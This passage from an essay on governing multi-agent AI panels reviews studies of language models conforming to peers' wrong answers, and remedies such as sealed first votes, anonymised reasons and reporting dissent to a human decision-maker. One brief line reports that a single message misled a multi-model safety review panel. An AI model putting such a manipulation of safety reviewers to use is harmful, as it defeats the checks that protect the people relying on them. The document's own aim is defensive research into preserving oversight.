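Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has revised since, binds federal departments. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the result, test the system for unintended bias and monitor its outcomes. It must also tell people how to challenge a decision. A person must make the final decision when the impact is high.

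The directive covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, so a panel of agents would have to be tested. But it applies only to administrative decisions that affect someone's rights or interests. A federal department that used agents to help decide one owner's licence application would have to follow the directive, while advice on whether to create a cap would fall outside it. The directive also does not specifically require departments to compare agents' answers before and after they confer.

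Guidance on AI agents has begun to appear. The 2026 Australian report recommends Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which Australia's signals intelligence agency released with its Five Eyes partners. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on single agents, but they also draw on Singapore's framework for some controls on what passes between agents.

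### Whether general duties are enough

One reasonable objection is that no special rule is necessary, because a panel is a system and a duty to test a system includes a duty to test the panel. The European Commission takes this approach when it classifies a court tool that extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the judgment. It assesses the tool "in its combined configuration" rather than part by part. The law also does without a special offence of groupthink in human committees. If a committee causes harm, a court can ask whether its members took proper care, and members who know this have a reason to take it.

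A rule about conformity could also become outdated quickly, because legislators might easily write it for arrangements that nobody ends up using. Reid and colleagues talked with companies in mid-2026 and found that few organisations had deliberately connected agents with one another, apart from uses such as coding.

This objection is strong for content moderation. One platform controls the panel, and people can label a sample of posts, so comparing the panel's verdicts with those labels would show how many were wrong, even if no one understood why. The remaining difficulty is mostly enforcement.

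An ordinary accuracy test can miss a false consensus. A panel whose members all copy the first member may be right 80 per cent of the time and pass a test that requires 80 per cent accuracy. But its verdicts are always unanimous, so a reader who assumed that the agents had worked independently would trust those verdicts far too much. A regulator could fix this under existing duties by asking how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

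General duties to test are much less useful for policy advice, because there may be no known correct recommendation to test against. The housing panel's memo could be well written and pass every check of its grammar, sources and arithmetic, because the rent figures were genuine. A reader would discover the missing objection only by comparing the memo with the first drafts. A general duty of care might lead a thoughtful official to do this, but a specific duty to keep the drafts would allow everyone else to do it too.

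The objection fails when several organisations run the agents. The voter's assistant and the agents of the water company, the consumer group and the newspaper could each pass a test separately, and no organisation would have a duty to test the four together. If the voter complained that she had received one opinion presented as four, each organisation could truthfully reply that its agent had worked as designed.

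## Design changes that protect independent judgement

The voter's assistant would have advised her better on the reservoir bond if it had ignored the three agents it consulted. But an assistant that always ignored other agents would not learn from them that the old reservoir was leaking. A remedy for conformity therefore has to protect both resistance and receptivity. Resistance is how often an agent keeps a correct answer it reached alone when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it corrects a wrong one when its peers are right. An agent that never changes its answer has perfect resistance and no receptivity, and one that always copies its peers has the reverse.

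### Six remedies, scored on both qualities

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, scored six remedies for conformity on resistance to wrong peers and receptivity to correct ones. They tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. The researchers then repeated the questions with four scripted peers who all gave the same answer, which was wrong if the model had first answered correctly and right if it had not.

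The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice), GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) and SimpleQA (factual recall, no answer options). With no remedy, the models adopted their peers' wrong answer on 22.8 per cent of the MMLU questions they had got right, 54.8 per cent of those from GPQA and 71.0 per cent of those from SimpleQA.

The remedies all worked through the prompt:

- **Devil's advocate:** one of the four peers gives a different wrong answer.
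- **Question distillation:** the model should focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- **Empowered persona:** the model is a confident, independent expert.
- **Reflection:** the model should reconsider the question on its merits before answering.
- **Anchored reconsideration:** the model should change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.
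- **Reasoning first:** the model should work through the question step by step, then answer.

The first row below gives the starting levels on matched questions, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. Each cell lists resistance first, then receptivity.

| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.9% / 59.6% | 41.1% / 70.0% | 17.8% / 94.3% |
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
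| Question distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

Apart from reasoning on MMLU, every remedy that raised resistance lowered receptivity. On each dataset, average receptivity falls roughly linearly as average resistance rises across the first five remedies and the no-remedy case. Hussain and Nielbo explain that the model has only its own answer and its peers' answers to judge from. An instruction can make it favour one or the other, but it can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one. They wrote their own remedy, anchored reconsideration, to avoid this trade-off, but it failed to do so.

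Whether reflection is worth using depends on how often the peers are wrong. Suppose the MMLU averages apply to an agent that is right 70 per cent of the time alone. Reflection then raises its accuracy only if its unanimous peers are wrong more than about 45 per cent of the time. For an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time alone, the threshold is about 18 per cent, because it has more correct answers to protect and fewer mistakes for its peers to correct.

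Reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity, without trading one for the other, where a model could work out the answer for itself. In 20 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed clearly in the other 37 subjects, which depend mostly on recall. Many GPQA questions can also be worked out, but these models got only 37 per cent of GPQA right, so their reasoning was often wrong. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, which weakens the finding, although a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

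Showing a model its own first answer is a simple remedy that the study's prompts left out. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in far less often when it could see that answer. Keeping the first answer in view might therefore make an agent much more resistant to group opinion, but it could also make the agent less likely to correct its mistakes.

### Personas and reflection in BenchForm

Weng and colleagues had reported more encouraging results for two of these remedies. When they replaced the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with personas that encouraged independent thought, the independence rate rose from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent in Llama 3 70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 per cent in Qwen2 72B.

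However, the conformity rate also fell under Correct Guidance, where the peers are right, so the personas had made the models less receptive. BenchForm's results already showed the trade-off that Hussain and Nielbo measured, but there it looked like part of the improvement.

Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers after responding. Llama 3 70B improved greatly, and its independence rate rose to 68.5 per cent. But under the Trust protocol, Qwen2 72B lost 45.0 per cent of its correct answers, up from 30.5 per cent, because it tended to discard its own answer on reflection and side with the majority. Developers would therefore have to test such a prompt on each model they use. In safety panels, too, follow-up prompts repaired only part of the damage.

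Instructions take almost no effort to add, and making an agent less receptive to its peers may be acceptable when those peers are unreliable. An assistant that consults unknown agents on the open internet loses less by ignoring them than a housing agent would by ignoring colleagues who have read the same files.

### An assigned dissenter, and a summary instead of a list

The devil's advocate and question distillation come from a 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues, who tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The devil's advocate worked on opinion questions as well as factual ones, and it also reduced sycophancy. When a user stated a wrong answer, Llama 3 8B agreed 25 per cent of the time, but 12 per cent if the prompt also mentioned a second wrong answer. The users were always wrong, so the test could not show whether the model had also become worse at accepting a user's correction.

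In the larger test by Hussain and Nielbo, the devil's advocate lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU, but a dissenter who gave the correct answer helped. The models conformed on 15.3 per cent of MMLU questions with three wrong peers and one right one, compared with 22.8 per cent with four wrong peers. Some of that drop may come from having one fewer wrong peer.

An agent assigned to challenge the majority's view would be more useful if it looked for evidence against that view and admitted when it found none. If it has to oppose every recommendation, it will object to sound ones too, and officials will learn to ignore its objections.

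A dissenter's track record may also matter. In one BenchForm test, Qwen2 72B lost 30.0 per cent of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong, but 39.9 per cent when one peer that had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the right answer.

Question distillation originally meant summarising the earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 8B gave a lot of weight to the repeated answers in its prompt, so they replaced the list with one line from an "organiser" saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially. Hussain and Nielbo's version kept the repeated answers and told the model to ignore their framing, so the effect of a real summary on receptivity is still unknown. A summary also still tells the model that everyone agreed, which is the most misleading detail. In the safety panels that Hu and Qu tested, a vote tally was as harmful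 as a list of comments.

### Sealed first votes

The most direct remedy is to collect each agent's vote before it sees the others' votes. The builder starts each agent in its own new conversation, which contains only the question and the source material, and stores its answer where the other agents cannot read it. This prevents the agents from conforming to one another at this stage, but also from correcting one another's mistakes.

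Removing discussion between agents often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate. For Qwen2.5 7B, voting without discussion raised average accuracy on seven tests from 72.1 to 76.9 per cent.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theory in which debate makes agents more alike without making them more accurate on average. Suppose an agent has seven units of support for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and so chooses the right one 70 per cent of the time. It then adds one unit for each peer's answer. If two peers are also right 70 per cent of the time, they add on average 1.4 units to the right answer and 0.6 to the wrong one. The agent now has, on average, 8.4 units out of 12 behind the right answer, which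 is still 70 per cent. A rival theory treats each reply as evidence about an underlying concept, and includes a proof that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. The first theory counts only answers, so it may fit agents that exchange bare verdicts better than agents that exchange good reasons.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, October 2026) compared debate with independent reflection. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, while three control copies reconsidered their own replies for three rounds without seeing one another's.

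| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone. Debate might add a point of accuracy for someone who used only the majority verdict, but it would more often mislead someone who took unanimity as a sign of safety.

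*POIROT* (2026) found a similar loss in groups of agents that had to work out which of them had caused a failure. The agents were unanimous in 0 to 39 per cent of cases when they voted alone, and in 30 to 79 per cent when they had read one another's self-assessments. In one set of cases, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20 to 36 per cent, but the group's verdict did not improve.

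Sealed votes work badly when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents received some shared search results and some documents of their own, and on most tasks a majority could not find the answer at first. A sealed vote would usually be wrong on those tasks, so the agents need to share what they have found. By contrast, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate always lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions, where no agent had documents that the others lacked. A panel should therefore share evidence after the first vote if its members hold different evidence.

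### Hiding who said what

Designers can also let agents read answers without being told which agent wrote them. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates among five agents, each of which saw its own previous answer and one peer's, normally labelled as such. In 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, the labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer. Without the labels, Qwen2.5 32B abandoned correct medical answers for wrong ones 64.3 per cent less often, and accepted corrections only 14.9 per cent less often.

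This looks better than the trade-offs that come with instructions, perhaps because it removes a misleading cue instead of asking the model to ignore it. But each agent faced only one peer, and these are relative changes in a single favourable case. Choi and colleagues also report that, for the same model, the gap between following the peer and keeping its own answer fell from 0.608 to 0.024. An agent that picked one of the two unlabelled answers at random would have a gap of zero, so the smaller gap does not show better judgement.

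The direction of the effect is also uncertain. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's own answer and a peer's, all three models favoured whichever text was labelled "own". One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had favoured the peer in the earlier study. Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning, which may explain the difference.

Anonymity seems clearly worthwhile when labels carry no information, as with the group colours that swayed the models Soffer and colleagues tested. But it hides useful information when some peers are better judges. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record moved all three models more than a professor's title did, so an agent may be able to use accurate information about its peers' reliability. A builder could hide names and titles but show each peer's measured record on similar questions, if one exists.

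### Weighting by confidence, and choosing who sees whom

A panel can give more weight to agents that say they are sure. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged true or false. Groups of seven agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, all now old models. After each round, a formula combined an agent's own verdict with those of the neighbours it could see:

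s = [αpy + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] ÷ [αp + (1 − α)Σpⱼ]

The agent's verdict y is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and p is its stated confidence. For each neighbour j, yⱼ is the verdict and pⱼ the stated confidence. The weight α runs from 0, where only the neighbours count, to 1, where only the agent does. The new verdict is "false" if s is at least 0.5.

Suppose α is 0.75 and an agent is 90 per cent confident that a claim is true. If two neighbours say "false", each with 60 per cent confidence, the score for "false" is 0.31 and the agent keeps its verdict. With six such neighbours, the score rises to 0.57 and the agent switches its verdict to "false". The number of neighbours can therefore matter more than how confident each one is.

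An α of 0.75 usually worked best. When every GPT-4o agent saw all six others, the group was right 85 per cent of the time with α at 0.75, 74 per cent with α at 0, and 76 per cent without the formula. When each agent saw only two neighbours, the group was right at most 79 per cent of the time, and agreement took 5.1 rounds instead of 3.4. Wider contact helped on average, but Han and colleagues found that it also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence.

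Another experiment used a star network, in which six agents report to a hub that decides. The hub agreed more with agents that ran on its own model, and a strong hub with some weaker advisers did better than a weak hub with some stronger ones. A city that uses this design should make its best model the hub, but that model's blind spots would then strongly affect the city's decisions.

The exact figures should be treated with caution. The outer agents in the star judged each claim once, without seeing any peer, so α should not have affected them. Yet their accuracy with GPT-4o ranged from 65 to 77 per cent as α changed, so something other than the weighting must have caused the variation. The method also assumes that stated confidence is informative, but Han and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect an assertive style. Weighting does not correct for copying either. In *Multi-Agent LLM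 Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), three agents with confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 give an action a score of 2.4, and the score would be the same if two of them had copied the first.

### Mixing model families

Combining models from different companies improves a vote's accuracy less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging how pairs of sentences relate were worth about two independent votes. Dropping one judge raised accuracy in six cases out of nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised it by 1.3 points. Builders should therefore choose models that have rarely been wrong on the same past cases, rather than just models from different companies.

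Mixing models from different families does little to protect a panel when all of them see the same cue. Hu and Qu used a single message to mislead a safety panel that included models from five families. The remedy in that case is to remove the message, or at least hide it from some of the reviewers.

### Checking the answer, and training for independence

If agents do better when they can work out an answer, they might also do better when they can look it up. Hussain and Nielbo predict that access to a search or a tool would raise both resistance and receptivity in cases where reasoning alone does not, but they have not tested this. The prediction is plausible, because a housing agent that can open the city's calendar of events does not have to guess whether the other agents are right about the world's fair. But each agent should run its own search, because a page they all read becomes a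 shared cue.

Training offers a more lasting change than a prompt. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built quiz contests in which peers supported or opposed a model's answer. They compared prompts, training on model answers, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with peers present and a reward for the correct answer gave the best overall performance. But when peers joined in, the trained models lost more accuracy than the original models did.

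A model can become more useful in a group even if the gap between its accuracy alone and among peers widens. If training raised its accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent alone, and from 58 to 68 per cent among peers, the model would be more sensitive to peers but still more accurate among them than before. A more serious problem is that trust in the contests depended on how often a peer agreed with the model's own past answers, right or wrong, so a peer with the same blind spots would look reliable. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) aims more directly at the skill an adviser needs, using reinforcement learning to teach models which peers are reliable. Any such training has to include peers who are right, because otherwise it will reward models for being stubborn.

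### A procedure for a panel of six

A housing office could combine several of these remedies when it asks six agents whether to cap holiday lets.

1. Each agent works in a separate context, with the question and the city's files but no earlier verdict. It records a vote, its reasons and its sources, and the system locks the record.
2. The system gathers the reasons into one list without names, votes or counts. A reason that four agents gave appears once. The order differs for each agent.
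3. Each agent sees its own first answer and the list, checks any source it doubts, and votes again in secret. If it changes its vote, it states why.
4. As a control, a second copy of each agent reconsiders its first answer without the list.
5. The office receives both votes, the control and every change. If two or more agents changed their votes, or the majority changed sides, the question goes to a person before anyone drafts a recommendation.

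Here is what the housing director might see, in invented numbers:

| Agent | Sealed vote | After reading reasons | After rethinking alone | Stated reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cap | Cap | Cap | |
| B | Cap | Cap | Cap | |
| C | Cap | Cap | Cap | |
| D | No cap | Cap | No cap | The register shows that lets have doubled in three years |
| E | No cap | Cap | Cap | The cap seems proportionate on reflection |
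| F | No cap | No cap | No cap | |
| **For the cap** | **3** | **5** | **4** | |

Below the table, the sheet lists reasons that no other agent answered. The only one is agent F's point that the rent figures come from the year of the world's fair.

A single verdict would have shown the director only that the panel favoured the cap by five to one. Now she can see that the panel began evenly split. Agent D changed its vote only after reading the reasons, and she can open the register it cites. Agent E changed its vote even when it reconsidered alone, so its new vote is little evidence of the arguments' strength. She can also ask the statistics office about the rent figures before she signs anything.

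She should check D's reason without assuming that it caused the change. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 49 to 65 per cent of the cases in which agents changed their answers during debate, they already gave the new answer at this point. The explanation an agent writes afterwards may be a justification for a choice it has already made.

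Leaving out the tally will not remove peer influence either. In the same study, the reasoning in a peer's message swayed Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 more than the answer alone did. But reasons, unlike a vote count, give a person something to check. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses a similar sequence to estimate risks, with independent first estimates, anonymous feedback and then revision. However, its feedback combines the panel's answers, which for a yes-or-no recommendation would be very like a tally.

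### What the procedure costs, and what it misses

The panel needs eighteen answers instead of six, plus a step that merges the reasons. This is little extra work for a housing policy, but a lot for a platform that moderates millions of posts a day. Such a platform might collect only sealed votes and send split verdicts to a person.

The director's time is the scarcer resource. Suppose each agent independently changes its vote 10 per cent of the time when it is simply asked again. Two or more of the six will then change on about 11 per cent of questions, even if peers have no influence. If the office handles 200 questions a month and the director spends fifteen minutes on each one that reaches her, these changes will take up nearly six hours of her month. If the rate is 20 per cent, about a third of all questions will reach her. An office should measure this rate before it sets the threshold,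 since a person who receives too many false alarms will stop reading them.

A model that merges the reasons into one list may drop an unusual reason or make a weak one sound better, so the office should keep the originals and occasionally compare them with the list. An agent that argues well for a bad idea can still persuade the others, and the table will show their change of position but not the flaw in the argument.

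The procedure's main weakness is that it misses errors the agents already share. If all six trust the rent figures, the sealed vote may be six to none, the second vote will probably match it, and nothing will reach the director. Even a serious error would then leave no disagreement on record. More rounds or better anonymity would not help, because no agent has a correct view to protect. The office could send the director a random sample of unanimous recommendations, or have someone who knows the city review the files before the agents see them. It could also give one agent different sources. An agent that looked up rents in neighbouring towns might have noticed that they did not rise in the year of the fair.

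### Reporting dissent instead of one verdict

The strength of the evidence behind a final vote count depends on how the agents reached it. Suppose a question has a right answer, "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 70 per cent of the time. If six agents vote independently and split five to one, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that the majority is right. If they first split three to three and two then change sides, their independent votes give even odds, and any further support for the majority has to come from the reasons that persuaded those two. A decision-maker who sees only the final count cannot tell which of these happened, so she doesn't know whether she already has strong evidence or should read the argument that changed the two votes.

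There are fair objections to showing her the panel's disagreements. They may leave her with the work she wanted the panel to do. She might pick whichever dissent suits her and claim that the experts were divided. Dissent can also lead people to reject good advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people were less likely to accept a correction from a split panel than from a unanimous one.

These objections apply more to an unsorted list than to reporting dissent itself. The panel can still recommend the cap, as long as it also reports the sealed vote and the strongest unanswered objection. The director may then be slower to accept a sound recommendation. That is a drawback, but she can usually recover from a delay, whereas she cannot weigh an objection she never sees. If she still chooses the cap, she will have to explain why the world's fair does not matter, and the owners of the holiday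 lets can challenge her explanation.
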